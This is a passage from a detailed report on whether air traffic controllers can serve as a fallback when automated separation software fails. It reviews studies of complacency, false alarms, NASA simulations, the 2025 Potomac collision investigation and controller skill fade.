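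Their best defence of the model is that its total is more reliable than the individual estimates behind it. They fitted the model to the actual record of accidents and incidents, so if one estimate is too high, another must be too low. That is a good argument for a system with a long record, but automated separation with a human fallback has no record, so an error in the estimate for the controller would make the total wrong too.

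Better incident data would help only partly. EUROCONTROL's *Performance and safety Aspects of Short-term Conflict Alert* (2010) analysed real alerts, including some from French, Swiss and German providers, and recorded how controllers and pilots reacted. EUROCONTROL has also reviewed 254 serious incidents with 26 providers. But calculating the chance of recovery after a failure also requires counting the failures that somebody dealt with so quickly that no serious incident followed.

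Until such data exist, the more defensible use of these methods is one the National Research Council described from nuclear safety, where analysts reran a calculation with different human error rates to see when those rates made a difference. If software fails once in 100,000 conflicts and the target is one unresolved conflict in 100,000, the software meets the target without help from controllers. If the target is one in 500,000, controllers must recover from at least eight in ten of the software's failures, and the safety case must include evidence that they can do so in the densest traffic the design allows.

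## Noticing that the automation has failed

A takeover starts when the controller realises that one is needed. Some failures make this obvious and others give no sign at all.

### Announced and silent failures

If the radar feed to a controller's display stops, the system detects the loss, freezes the picture and draws a large cross over it. Nobody at the console will mistake the frozen picture for live traffic. The next few minutes may be very difficult, but the controllers do not have to discover the failure themselves.

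Automated separation assurance can fail silently, that is, without any warning. Suppose it is running normally but never lists one pair of converging jets, because of a wrong height in its data or a flaw in its code. The display looks the same as it would if the jets were safe, so to catch the failure the controller has to check aircraft that the software has given no reason to check. The missing pair could be anywhere in the sector. To be sure of finding it, the controller would have to repeat the entire search for conflicts, which is the work the software was designed to take over.

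Silent failures are a harder test of a human fallback than announced ones, because the controller has to notice the failure as well as take over. Designers can build alerts only for failures they anticipated, so unforeseen failures, which are the main reason for keeping a person, are likely to be silent.

Many failures fall between these extremes. The National Research Council pointed out that an abrupt failure leaves little time to prepare but is easy to notice. A sensor that slowly loses precision may go unnoticed. Intermittent faults are hard to diagnose because they may be gone when somebody checks. The council's example of a silent failure is a cruise ship whose satellite navigation failed because of a sensor problem. The ship drifted off course and ran aground near Nantucket. The crew had other ways to find their position but did not monitor them.

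### Why people miss rare failures

How well a person detects a signal depends partly on how clearly it stands out and partly on the person's response threshold, which is how much evidence they want before reacting. According to the National Research Council, many studies have found that people watching for rare events raise this threshold, so they miss more of the events or detect them later.

The shift is not simply laziness. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such judgements, gives the best threshold as

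(P(no failure) ÷ P(failure)) × (cost of a needless check ÷ cost of a missed failure).

The result is the threshold for reacting, meaning how many times more likely the evidence must be under a failure than under normal working before a reaction is worthwhile. If the software mishandles one conflict in 1,000, and missing a failure is 1,000 times as bad as a needless check, the threshold is about 1. The controller should then react to anything that looks more like a failure than like normal working. If the software improves to one failure in 100,000, the threshold rises to about 100, and even a rational controller would let some suspicious-looking traffic pass. Needless checks also do more harm in a busy sector, where they take time from other aircraft, and this raises the threshold further.

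People become complacent about reliable automation by attending to their other work instead, and this nearly always does no harm. The council cites Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's 1993 experiments with a simulated flight task. When the automation was highly and consistently reliable, people detected its failures less well than they detected the same kind of problem when working manually. The effect was strongest when they had several tasks at once and less apparent when they had only one. This suggests that people could see the failures when they looked, but that other tasks kept them from looking. A controller who no longer separates traffic will still have plenty of other tasks in a sector with more aircraft.

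In *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, Willems and Heiney (2002) used eye tracking to study sixteen working US controllers at three levels of automation and two levels of traffic. With more automation, the assistant controller looked less at the radar display and more at the conflict-finding tool's display. A conflict the tool missed would have been visible only on the radar display. Heavier traffic drew the assistant controller's gaze back to the radar display.

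Their other results were mixed. More automation generally lowered situation awareness, but on some measures awareness was lowest at the intermediate level. When expert observers saw a difference in performance, they favoured the more automated conditions. The experiment was designed to examine how controllers worked with the tool, not to test whether they would catch its omissions.

In a 1989 simulation by Thackray and Touchstone, people who had been monitoring for more than 90 minutes took longer to detect complex events, such as two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. Homendy (2026) cites the simulation in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

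Controllers may not notice that their awareness of the traffic has weakened. *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict* (Claudatos, 2018) summarises a 1999 experiment in which Willems and Truitt had controllers either manage simulated traffic or only monitor it. Those who only monitored did worse on tests of recall and awareness, but did not rate their own awareness lower. A centre could not safely rely on controllers to report that their awareness had weakened.

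### How much later monitors detect conflicts

Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) made the most direct comparison between controlling traffic and watching it. According to the research summary *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, 14 certified controllers each worked simulated traffic under four conditions, with an average of either 11 or 17 aircraft in the sector. In the active conditions, controllers found conflicts and resolved them by radio. In the passive conditions, pilots were responsible for keeping themselves apart, and controllers only clicked a button when they saw a conflict coming. The researchers reused the same traffic with rotated routes and changed call signs so that the conflicts would be equally difficult across conditions.

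On average, controllers detected conflicts 251 seconds ahead when controlling and 197 seconds ahead when monitoring. With 11 aircraft, monitoring did not delay detection. Nearly all of the difference came from dense traffic, where monitors detected conflicts 118 seconds later. That delay would use up four-fifths of the 148 seconds the controller had for noticing in the earlier head-on example.

Monitoring did not significantly increase the number of conflicts that controllers missed entirely, but denser traffic did, raising misses from 15 percent to 65 percent. Monitoring also did not reduce their workload, perhaps because keeping watch took as much effort as resolving conflicts. Controllers remembered 17 percent of the aircraft's altitudes when controlling and 6 percent when monitoring, a difference that was only marginally significant.

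The experiment is good evidence that a monitoring controller finds conflicts later in heavy traffic. It is weaker evidence of how a controller would monitor software, because the participants were monitoring pilots, whom they may trust differently. The aircraft also flew outside the usual route structure, which was new to the participants, so practice might reduce the delay.

Metzger and Parasuraman came closer to testing a silent software failure in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005). They gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than they were with no aid. Both results matter for safety, because an aid that helps with many conflicts may be worth having even if it makes an occasional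 one harder to catch.

Arathi Sethumadhavan tested whether experiencing a failure makes people more careful. *Less automation better for controllers* (Wood, 2009) reported the study for General Aviation News. Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic simulator and divided them into four groups. The first group had only colour-coded heights. Software highlighted possible collisions for the second group, highlighted them and recommended solutions for the third, and resolved the conflicts automatically for the fourth. When the simulation froze, the first group could reconstruct the traffic from memory far better than the others.

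The automation then failed, and the groups with more automation were less able to detect impending collisions. Sethumadhavan expected this to make them more cautious, so she had them complete another scenario in which the automation failed again. The groups with more automation were still slower to detect the failure. This makes it less likely that an occasional real failure would keep human fallbacks alert. But the participants were trained for the experiment and were not professional controllers, who might learn more from a single failure.

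Automation can also help people notice conflicts by taking other work away. Claudatos analysed NASA simulations in which eight retired controllers, with an average of 25 years' experience, had to detect conflicts but not resolve them. In some of the hour-long runs they also dealt with handovers and pilots' first calls, and in others software did this. The average warning time below counts a missed conflict as zero seconds.

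| Average traffic | Who did the routine tasks | Average warning before loss of separation | Conflicts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 12 aircraft | Controller | 247 seconds | 5% |
| About 15 aircraft | Controller | 304 seconds | 11% |
| About 12 aircraft | Software | 259 seconds | 3% |
| About 15 aircraft | Software | 286 seconds | 4% |

In the heavier traffic, controllers missed fewer conflicts when software did the routine tasks. They also gave more warning in heavier traffic than in lighter traffic, the reverse of what Metzger and Parasuraman had found. Claudatos suggests that they may have waited to mark a conflict until they would normally have acted on it, in which case the warning times do not measure when they noticed it. Automating the routine tasks made no statistically significant difference to the warning times, which is unsurprising with eight people. Controllers found the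 conflicts themselves throughout, and no automation failed, so the result supports relieving controllers of routine tasks but does not support having them monitor automation.

The miss rate was 65 percent in the simulation with 17 aircraft and no more than 11 percent in the one with about 15. Two extra aircraft can hardly explain that difference, and the unfamiliar, unstructured traffic in the earlier experiment probably explains more of it. Using either figure in a safety case for a different sector would be a mistake.

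Detection times vary just as widely among controllers who are actively working. Homendy cites a 2021 study by Crutchfield and colleagues in which expert tower controllers' average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. The longest average exceeds the time the controller has in the head-on example.

### What participants expect

All of these participants knew they were in an experiment, and most knew they were there to find conflicts. In Claudatos's data, a conflict occurred every 263 seconds on average. Failures of good software would be much rarer. At the earlier centre, 1,000 conflicts a day shared among 100 controllers would give each controller 10. If the software failed in one conflict in 1,000, each controller would meet a failure about every 100 days. If it failed in one in 100,000, each would meet one about every 27 years, and many would retire without seeing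 any.

An experimenter can better approximate a real failure by letting the automation work perfectly for a long time and then making it fail without warning. This works properly only once per participant, because participants will be suspicious afterwards. If 14 controllers each face one such failure and three miss it, the estimated miss rate is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 51 percent. To narrow that interval much, researchers would need hundreds of controllers, who are expensive and usually needed at work.

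Simulator results therefore probably overstate how well monitors would perform in service, although unfamiliar airspace, new tools and the lack of real danger have the opposite effect. It seems safer to rely on the general findings that monitoring delays detection in dense traffic and that reliable automation draws attention elsewhere than on any particular number of seconds.

### Alarms and the false-alarm problem

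An alarm can alert the controller to a failure that would otherwise give no warning, but the controller has to believe the alarm. If separation software misses two converging jets, the short-term conflict alert can still detect them from their radar tracks, as long as the fault is not in the tracks themselves.

The National Research Council uses a hypothetical warning system to show why noticing a failure may be difficult. The system detects 99.9 percent of hazardous situations and gives a false alarm in 5.9 percent of safe ones. If one situation in 1,000 is hazardous, a million situations include 1,000 hazardous ones, and the system sounds for 999 of them. It also sounds for 58,941 of the 999,000 safe ones, so only one alarm in 60 is real.

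In general, with a hit rate *h*, a false-alarm rate *f* and a proportion *p* of hazardous situations, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(hazard, given an alarm) = *hp* ÷ (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Raising the hit rate would hardly help, because it is already almost perfect. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5.9 to about 0.1 percent. With the same sensors, designers could do this only by making the system less sensitive, which would cause it to miss more real hazards. They generally make conflict alerts more sensitive instead, because a missed collision is much worse than a needless warning.

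As automation fails less often, a larger share of the alarms warning of its failure are false. Suppose the same warning system monitors separation software whose failures become a hundred times rarer, falling from one situation in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Then only about one alarm in 5,900 is real. The alarm is as accurate as before, but a controller would have much less reason to believe it. More reliable automation tends to make people less reliable monitors, as Shorrock and Straeter noted, and it also makes the alarms that are supposed to compensate less credible.

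The share of conflict alerts that are false or nuisances varies widely in real operations. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai estimated that 62 percent of US en-route conflict alerts and 44 percent of those near airports were nuisances, based partly on how long the alerts lasted and whether controllers responded. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that expert reviewers judged 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace to be false, an even worse rate than in the council's example.

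People who hear many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports this effect in a laboratory study of student pilots. As a cockpit traffic warning became more prone to false alerts, the students complied with it less and did better at their other task, apparently because they were giving the warnings less attention.

Controllers at work seem to behave differently. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. They classed 47 percent of the alerts as false. For each alert, they also checked whether an aircraft changed its path, how long that took, and whether the aircraft lost separation. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more ignored alerts, slower responses or more losses of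 separation.

This evidence comes from ordinary work, so it avoids the problem of participants who expect a test. But five facilities is a small sample for finding a relationship between false alerts and responses, and a radar track shows that an aircraft turned but not why. About half the alerts were true, so the result may not hold where nearly all of them are false.

The researchers' explanation matters more for human fallback. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They were separating the traffic and had already seen the conflict, and they could probably tell a false alert from a true one because they knew what the aircraft were doing. For a controller who had only been watching software, the alert might be the first sign of trouble, and a history of false alerts could matter much more.

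### The conflict alert before the 2025 Washington collision

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation of the January 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport, published in 2026, shows how a true alert can fail to prevent an accident even when a controller responds to it. No automation had failed, and the tower controller was actively directing traffic. But he had approved the helicopter crew's request to keep clear of the airliner by sight, a procedure called visual separation, so he was monitoring the crew's separation from the airliner rather than separating the two aircraft himself.

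He was also busy, handling both aeroplanes and helicopters by himself that night, with as many as 12 aircraft at a time. He exchanged 29 radio transmissions with them in the two minutes before the collision. The conflict alert activated about 26 seconds before the collision, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). About six seconds later, he asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. A brief press of a microphone switch in the helicopter blocked part of that instruction. The crew said they could see the jet and again asked to separate visually. He approved the request, and was talking to another airliner when the helicopter and the jet collided.

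The controller noticed the conflict quickly. He recalled spotting it during his own scan, so the alert may not have been what drew his attention. But FAA rules called for a safety alert, which tells a pilot where the other aircraft is and, if feasible, offers a way to avoid it. The investigators concluded that either crew could have acted on a safety alert in time. Homendy's account gives two likely reasons why he asked a question instead. A question takes less thought than a full safety alert when time is short, and he expected the helicopter to stay clear because visual separation had worked so many times before. He trusted the crew much as people come to trust reliable automation.

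The alert did little to correct that expectation. It has the same sound and flashing letters whether the danger is remote or immediate, so the controller has to judge the severity. Alert tones are audible in 18 of his transmissions from the preceding half hour, and investigators counted five separate alerts in the last 18 minutes. Controllers at the tower told the NTSB that alerts often sounded for aircraft on diverging paths, or continued after they had dealt with the conflict.

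Wilson (2026), who led the investigation's work on controllers' performance, called desensitisation "a concern" in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. Wilson argued that clearer signs of severity would reduce the mental effort and speed up the response. The concern is reasonable, but this controller reacted within about six seconds, which is not good evidence that false alerts had made him ignore a true one. Clearer signs of severity might have helped more with what he did next.

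Two other people in the tower could have helped. An assistant controller, whose duties included watching for conflicts, was writing down helicopter details when she heard the alert. The supervisor saw the collision but did not remember the alert. He had been in position for over two hours, and the NTSB concluded that this long stretch and his complacency had probably made him less attentive. Of the three, his job was closest to that of a human fallback, because he was overseeing the operation without controlling any aircraft.

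Investigators reconstructed what everyone was paying attention to from recordings and interviews, and they already knew the outcome, so these judgements are less certain than the timings. AVweb's *NTSB DCA midair collision was preventable* reported that the board put most of the blame on a helicopter route that ran too close to a runway approach, and on the organisations that had not dealt with known risks, rather than on the alert.

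## Taking over the traffic after a failure

A controller who knows that the separation software has failed still has to find out what the aircraft are doing, decide which conflict is most urgent, choose a safe instruction, get it to a pilot and check that the aircraft follows it, all while the traffic keeps moving.

EUROCONTROL's 2004 framework for recovering from technical failures, by Shorrock and Straeter, separates the controllers' work from the engineers'. Either group may detect the failure. Engineers then diagnose its cause and correct it. Controllers interpret the failure by working out what it affects and what they can still rely on, and they mitigate its effects on the traffic. The order can vary, so a controller may turn two jets away from each other first and learn only later why the software missed the conflict.

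How much work the controller has to do depends largely on how they interpret the failure. If the software missed one pair of jets because of one wrong height, the controller can resolve that conflict and leave the rest of the sector to the software. If the fault affects every prediction, the controller has to treat every pair as unchecked. Early on, the controller may not know which is true. According to research that Shorrock and Straeter cite, people tend to shift from complete trust in a device to complete distrust once they have seen it fail. A controller who reacted this way to one missed conflict might take back a whole sector that the software was still handling well.

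### Rebuilding the picture

The controller needs an overview of the traffic before choosing an instruction, and people who have only been watching tend to have a poorer overview. Shorrock and Straeter describe a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which people did a car navigation task with five levels of automation. They understood the situation less well under full automation than at intermediate levels, and they had more trouble doing the task themselves afterward.

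Controllers can also lose track of the traffic after the failure. In 2001, Low and Donohoe simulated radar failures in two London sectors with medium to heavy traffic, in what Shorrock and Straeter call a rare study of recovery in air traffic control. When the display lost the aircraft's call signs and heights, controllers searched it more slowly. They concentrated on the areas around Heathrow and Gatwick and paid little or no attention to the rest. When the radar failed completely, they kept scanning the blank display for a while much as they had before. Their awareness of the traffic declined as the failure went on, because their knowledge of the aircraft's positions became less accurate.

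Unlike a human fallback, these controllers had been directing the traffic until the failure. But a failure of the separation software would not necessarily affect the radar, so the fallback could still see the traffic while catching up.

### NASA's simulations of automated separation

Between 2007 and 2012, NASA's Ames Research Center ran a series of simulations in which software resolved routine conflicts and controllers handled the exceptions. *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010) summarises the early ones. The 2007 simulation compared manual, software-assisted and fully automatic conflict resolution at one, two and three times the traffic levels of the time. Automation improved safety and efficiency, particularly in heavy traffic, and reduced workload.

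The 2008 simulation, run at two and three times the traffic of the day, came closer to testing a fallback. Software managed the aircraft's flight paths, and controllers handled pilots' requests that the software had passed to them, scripted abnormal events and urgent conflicts. The controllers had a tool that calculated emergency turns for only some of the urgent conflicts. The software resolved 98 percent of the conflicts it found in good time. The controllers and the tool resolved 75 percent of the urgent conflicts. That is a poor result for a last-minute fallback, especially since the software was still managing the rest of the traffic.

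In 2010, six FAA managers with current radar qualifications and four recently retired controllers worked 30-minute runs. Software checked for conflicts up to 12 minutes ahead. Like the 2012 prototype, it sent emergency turns directly to the aircraft when a conflict was less than two minutes away. It passed a conflict to the controller if resolving it required a turn of more than 31 degrees, about half the later limit of 60.

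When traffic rose from about 1.5 to about 2 times the level of the day, losses of separation rose from two to 18. NASA counted a loss only when the aircraft were also within 800 feet vertically, which is more lenient than the 1,000-foot minimum. The number of conflicts rose by about 70 percent between the two traffic levels, so each conflict became about five times as likely to end in a loss of separation. That ratio is very uncertain because there were only two losses at the lower level, but the increase is worrying for a system meant to allow more traffic.

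Average workload rose only from about 1.8 to 2.2 on a six-point scale, so overwork probably does not explain most of the extra losses. Homola and colleagues found that late detection played a significant role, as did the difficulty of predicting the paths of climbing and descending aircraft. Controllers did notice that something was wrong, rating the operation as safe 91 percent of the time in the lighter traffic but only 68 percent in the heavier traffic.

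### How much notice the controller had

*Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment*, by Homola, Martin and colleagues, is a separate analysis of four three-hour runs from the same 2010 trial. The runs covered eight sectors, with storms to avoid and arrival times to meet. A sector sometimes held more than 60 aircraft. The software detected 2,819 conflicts, 87 percent of them at least three minutes before the aircraft would lose separation.

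There were 42 losses of separation, or one for every two and a quarter hours that a sector was open. In each case, the software had detected the conflict with less than three minutes left or had not detected it at all. None of the 2,458 conflicts detected earlier led directly to a loss. This is good evidence that controllers can handle exceptions when working software identifies the aircraft and leaves several minutes to act. It also suggests that the fallback is weakest when the software fails to predict a conflict, which is when the controller is needed most. Sixty-nine percent of the losses involved climbing or descending aircraft, whose paths are harder to predict.

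The emergency turns did not reliably make up for late detection. In 22 of the 42 losses, the software's emergency turn either caused the loss or failed to prevent it. Once a turn had taken an aircraft off its planned route, the software could look for conflicts only five minutes ahead along the aircraft's current heading, and the controller had to guide the aircraft back. Participants, who could not switch the function off, complained that some turns led to further conflicts. A controller who takes over late may therefore have to finish the software's manoeuvres as well as resolve the original conflict.

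Homola and colleagues asked whether a controller who intervenes in a conflict should become responsible for it. Everyone who answered said yes, though some attached conditions in their comments. One called responsibility "a VERY grey area" if the computer left only a minute or two to act.

The controllers in these runs sent 69 percent of all instructions, about one a minute in each sector. Most of their instructions were to keep aircraft on schedule, steer them around storms or return them to their routes, and only 8 percent were purely to resolve conflicts. This work gave them a reason to keep watching the traffic, which a human fallback with nothing else to do would not have.

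### The most automated condition

In August 2012, NASA compared four stages of automation, the last of which was the trial that Cabrall and colleagues described. Mercer, Homola and colleagues reported the whole comparison in *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*. Five controllers worked six 40-minute runs at each stage. The table gives the alert threshold for the number of aircraft in a sector, which NASA raised from one stage to the next, and the average workload on a scale from 1 to 6.

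| Stage | Aircraft threshold | Who resolved conflicts | Losses of separation | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-current | 18 | Controller | 2 | Nearly 3 |
| Minimum | 22 | Controller, with a tool for testing solutions | 6 | Nearly 3 |
| Moderate | 27 | Controller, with solutions suggested by software | 15 | Nearly 3 |
| Maximum | 36 | Software, with exceptions left to the controller | 2 | Just under 2 |

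Mercer and colleagues concluded that overall performance was best at the maximum stage, the most automated of the four. It had the most traffic, the lowest workload and the highest ratings for situation awareness and acceptability. It had no more losses of separation than the near-current stage, which had half as much traffic, but some aircraft still got too close to each other.

Cabrall and colleagues attributed both losses at the maximum stage to the simulation. In one, a person playing a pilot did not follow an instruction to stay at a certain height. In the other, the scenario placed two departing aircraft too close together before they reached the test sectors. Both pairs stayed at least four and a half nautical miles apart. It is reasonable to discount the loss caused by the badly written scenario, but real pilots also sometimes fail to follow instructions, and a separation system has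 to cope when they do.

The comparison between stages has other weaknesses. The controllers all worked the stages in the same order, so they had the most practice by the time they reached the maximum stage. Traffic, aircraft equipment and automation also changed together, which makes it hard to tell what caused the differences. The controllers rated their own situation awareness, and people who monitor may not notice when theirs weakens.

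The 15 losses at the moderate stage are harder to explain. The software detected about as many conflicts there as at the maximum stage, despite far fewer aircraft. Mercer and colleagues suspected that the controllers' own instructions had created extra conflicts, but said this needed further analysis. If they were right, the number of conflicts a controller faces after taking over may depend partly on the quality of the first few instructions.

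Controllers at the maximum stage also chose to take over some decisions from the software. They blocked it from sending its own conflict solutions to an aircraft 100 times, usually for both aircraft in a conflict, and kept the block in place for just under two minutes on average. The controller who did this most reported a higher workload than the others, and said there had been time to resolve the hardest conflict in one run "only because I saw the potential loss of separation before the computer". Another, who intervened less, thought that "the hardest part will be to keep the controllers engaged".

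Even at this stage, the software sent only 288 of the 709 instructions without a controller's involvement. The voluntary takeovers show that controllers who are following the traffic can take back a pair of aircraft, but they provide little evidence of whether someone who has not been following it could do the same.

### Being handed a conflict

NASA later tested more directly whether it matters if controllers don't find the conflict themselves. In May 2015, eight retired controllers with an average of about 25 years' experience each worked a single simulated sector with up to 18 or 22 aircraft. They found and resolved conflicts themselves in one condition, and only resolved conflicts that software had found in the other.

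In the second condition, the researchers hid all the traffic so that controllers couldn't find conflicts themselves. When the software detected a conflict, the aircraft appeared on the display, with the conflicting pair highlighted, until the conflict was resolved. This is an extreme version of being out of the loop, since a real monitor could at least see the traffic.

In *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues measured the time from the detection of a conflict to the controller's instruction. Controllers gave an instruction within 30 seconds for 59 percent of the conflicts they found themselves and 49 percent of those the software found. The difference appeared at both traffic levels. Controllers took longer to respond to conflicts involving climbing or descending aircraft, whether they or the software found them, and gave an instruction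 within 30 seconds for only 36 percent of those the software found.

That looks like a clear cost of being handed a conflict, but a follow-up analysis made it less clear. The original figures combined 20-minute and 60-minute runs. Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, in *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, looked only at the 60-minute runs:

| Measure, 60-minute runs | Software found the conflict | Controller found the conflict |
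|---|---|---|
| Instruction within 30 seconds | 51% | 53% |
| Average time to instruction | 45 seconds | 68 seconds |
| Average workload (1 to 6) | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Questions about the traffic answered correctly | 72% | 76% |
| Average time to answer correctly | 7.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds |

The advantage of finding the conflict oneself had almost disappeared overall, although it remained in the heavier traffic, at 59 percent against 49. On average, controllers responded faster when the software had found the conflict, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mercer and colleagues suggested that the longer runs may have tired the controllers who had to do both tasks.

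The timings are not quite comparable, either. When controllers found a conflict themselves, timing began when they pressed a key to report it, though they may have been thinking about it before then. When the software found it, they sometimes had to sort out overlapping labels on the screen before they could act. Screen recordings also showed that controllers who had followed the traffic sometimes delayed an instruction on purpose to fit a larger plan, so a longer response time could be a sign of better control.

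Mercer and colleagues saw controllers change strategy when the software found the conflicts. The controllers tended to "see and fix", acting soon after the aircraft appeared and probably planning less. This may be right in an emergency with one conflict and plenty of empty sky, but in a crowded sector a quick change of altitude may put the aircraft in the path of another.

These figures suggest that the 18 seconds allowed for deciding on an instruction in the earlier head-on example was optimistic. If the decision took 45 seconds, the spare time after a two-minute conflict alert would fall from 47 seconds to 20. Handling eight conflicts one after another, with ten seconds of radio time each, would take over seven minutes instead of under four. Some of the 45 seconds was waiting that a controller could cut short in an emergency. But these controllers were also shown which two aircraft were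 in conflict, and they would lose that help if the detection software had failed too.

Mercer and colleagues also tested whether workload was related to response time. In the heavier traffic, controllers who were both finding and resolving conflicts tended to take longer when they reported a higher workload, and their times varied more. This relationship was just short of statistical significance and did not appear in the other conditions. The study had eight participants, so a centre could hardly use this result to predict who would cope with a takeover.

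### When all the automation stops

In NASA's 2010 and 2012 trials, the automation never failed completely. It sometimes detected a conflict late or could not solve it, but it kept handling the other aircraft while the controller worked on that conflict. A complete failure would give the controller every conflict in the sector at once.

In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) tested a complete stop of the automation with eight participants at Delft University of Technology. The four staff members and four students had taken part in similar experiments but were not professional controllers. They watched a fully automated sector with about 12 aircraft at a time. After seven or 29 minutes, an alarm sounded, the automation stopped and the participants had to control the traffic themselves. Four conflicts remained in the scenario.

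While the automation was running, participants answered a yes-or-no question about the traffic roughly every 100 seconds. The questions were meant to keep them engaged, not to measure how much they knew. Some were about simple facts, such as whether an aircraft was a heavy type. Harder ones required participants to predict, for example, whether one aircraft would need to overtake another to avoid a conflict with a third.

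Participants reported a jump in workload when the automation stopped. The jump was smaller after the harder questions, especially when participants had been monitoring for 29 minutes. But the harder questions did not significantly reduce the number of instructions participants gave or the share of time the conflict alert was active. Kim and colleagues pointed out that the questions may have improved people's knowledge of the traffic without giving them practice in controlling it. They thought the questions would probably distract professional controllers at work and might be more useful in training.

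No aircraft lost separation in any of the runs. That is encouraging, but it left little room for the experiment to show an improvement in safety. Everyone answered questions of one kind or the other, so the experiment also cannot show whether people did better by answering questions than by only watching.

The task was also simpler than real control in most respects. All the aircraft flew at the same height, participants gave instructions with a mouse instead of a radio, and they knew the automation might fail. But the simulation ran at twice normal speed, which halved the time they had to act. On balance, the experiment shows that alert people can take over a small, simplified sector after an obvious failure.

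None of these studies reports the automation stopping completely in a sector with two or three times normal traffic, which is the failure that matters most if automation is to increase capacity. The controller there would face problems that barely arise with 12 aircraft. NASA's displays for automated sectors showed most aircraft as a symbol with a height beside it. Full labels would have covered the screen, and Homola and colleagues expected that controllers would spend too much time moving the labels apart. After a failure, the controller would need the call signs on the full labels to speak to the pilots.

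Radio time would be a problem too. In the automated sectors, most instructions went to aircraft by data link. If that link failed with the rest of the system, a ten-second exchange with each aircraft would take six minutes for 36 aircraft and ten minutes for 60. Some aircraft could wait, but the controller would first have to work out which. Participants in the three-hour runs said detecting imminent conflicts without the software would have been "almost impossible".

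The moderate stage of the 2012 trial gives some idea of what might happen. Controllers at that stage directed the traffic throughout and had software that detected conflicts and suggested solutions. The aircraft threshold was also a quarter lower than at the maximum stage. They still had 15 losses of separation in four hours of simulated traffic across five sectors. Unfamiliar tools and a mixture of aircraft with and without data link may have contributed to the losses. But a controller who took over at the maximum stage after a complete failure would have more aircraft to separate, would know less about the traffic and would have no software to find conflicts.

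## Whether unused skills last

When the automation stops, the controller must predict where each aircraft will be in a few minutes, decide which problem to deal with first, and give clear radio instructions at the same time. Working controllers practise this on every shift, but a controller kept as a fallback would get little practice. Bainbridge expected unused skills to fade. For a safety case, how much they fade matters more than whether they do, and researchers have studied the extent of the loss more closely in pilots than in controllers.

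### The skills that automation takes over

Voller and Low (2004), in *Impact of Automation on Future Controller Skill Requirements*, devised a method for EUROCONTROL to predict which skills a new tool would affect. The analyst lists what the tool does, such as predicting flight paths, then identifies the mental processes it replaces and the controller's tasks that rely on them. A tool can make a skill obsolete, change how much controllers need it, or change how they use it. If software detected every conflict, controllers might only need to resolve them. Automated separation assurance would both detect and resolve conflicts, so controllers would need those skills only if the software failed.

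Voller and Low tried the method in 2002 on a simulation of data link, which sends instructions to aircraft as text. Seven working controllers described how their use of various skills had changed. At least one controller reported each of the 35 predicted changes, and four or more reported 26 of them. As predicted, they needed standard radio phrases less and spent less effort checking that pilots had repeated instructions correctly. They also reported some changes that the method had not predicted. The trial covered how much controllers used their skills, not whether they got worse at them. But it suggests that voice control would be among the first skills to go unpractised, and a controller would depend on it if the data link also failed.

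### Controllers after the traffic slump of 2020

The National Research Council said in 1998 that the size of the decline in controllers' skills was not well known, and the pandemic offered a chance to measure it. *The Effect to Human Performance and Wellbeing* (Vink, 2021) reports that European traffic had fallen by up to 95 percent by the end of May 2020. Controllers still separated aircraft themselves but had few to separate. Austro Control (2021), the Austrian air traffic control provider, noted that approach controllers were no longer using key skills such as managing stacks, in which arriving aircraft circle one above another while waiting to land.

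Vink, who worked there, surveyed 94 of its controllers in July 2020, 28 percent of those invited. Forty percent worried about skill fade, but 89 percent thought they were still performing well and safely. From the surveys and incident reports, Vink concluded that technical skills had not declined, and attributed this partly to simulator training. Some incident reports did mention staff being "rusty", as many were returning from long leave.

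Controllers were more pessimistic in *The Effect of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Air Traffic Controllers’ Performance* (2022), a survey of 56 people at three European airports. Seventy-eight percent agreed to some degree that their skills may have declined. Respondents at the large airport reported more decline than those at the smaller ones, perhaps because they had lost more of the heavy traffic that kept them in practice.

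Neither survey measured skill. The *Safety Issue Report* (2021) from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that people returning to work may overestimate or underestimate their own abilities. Incident reports do not settle the matter either, because when there are few aircraft, a controller who has become slow at finding conflicts has hardly any to miss. NATS's *Getting ready for regeneration* (2021) describes a refresher programme that the British provider ran before traffic recovered. The programme was a sensible precaution, but the recovery therefore could not show how those controllers would have coped without it.

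The size of the decline is still not well known because no one tested the same controllers on equally dense simulated traffic before and after the slump.

According to EASA, people whose skills have faded may still perform each task correctly but with more effort, which leaves less capacity for everything else. Light traffic could hide this decline because a controller would hardly need the spare capacity. EASA also expects procedures with many steps to fade fastest, while complex skills that people have practised thoroughly may last better. If so, a controller might still see a conflict coming but hesitate over an emergency procedure. EASA acknowledges that research on complex aviation skills is limited and that it borrowed some of these findings from medicine and the military.

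### What airline pilots keep and lose

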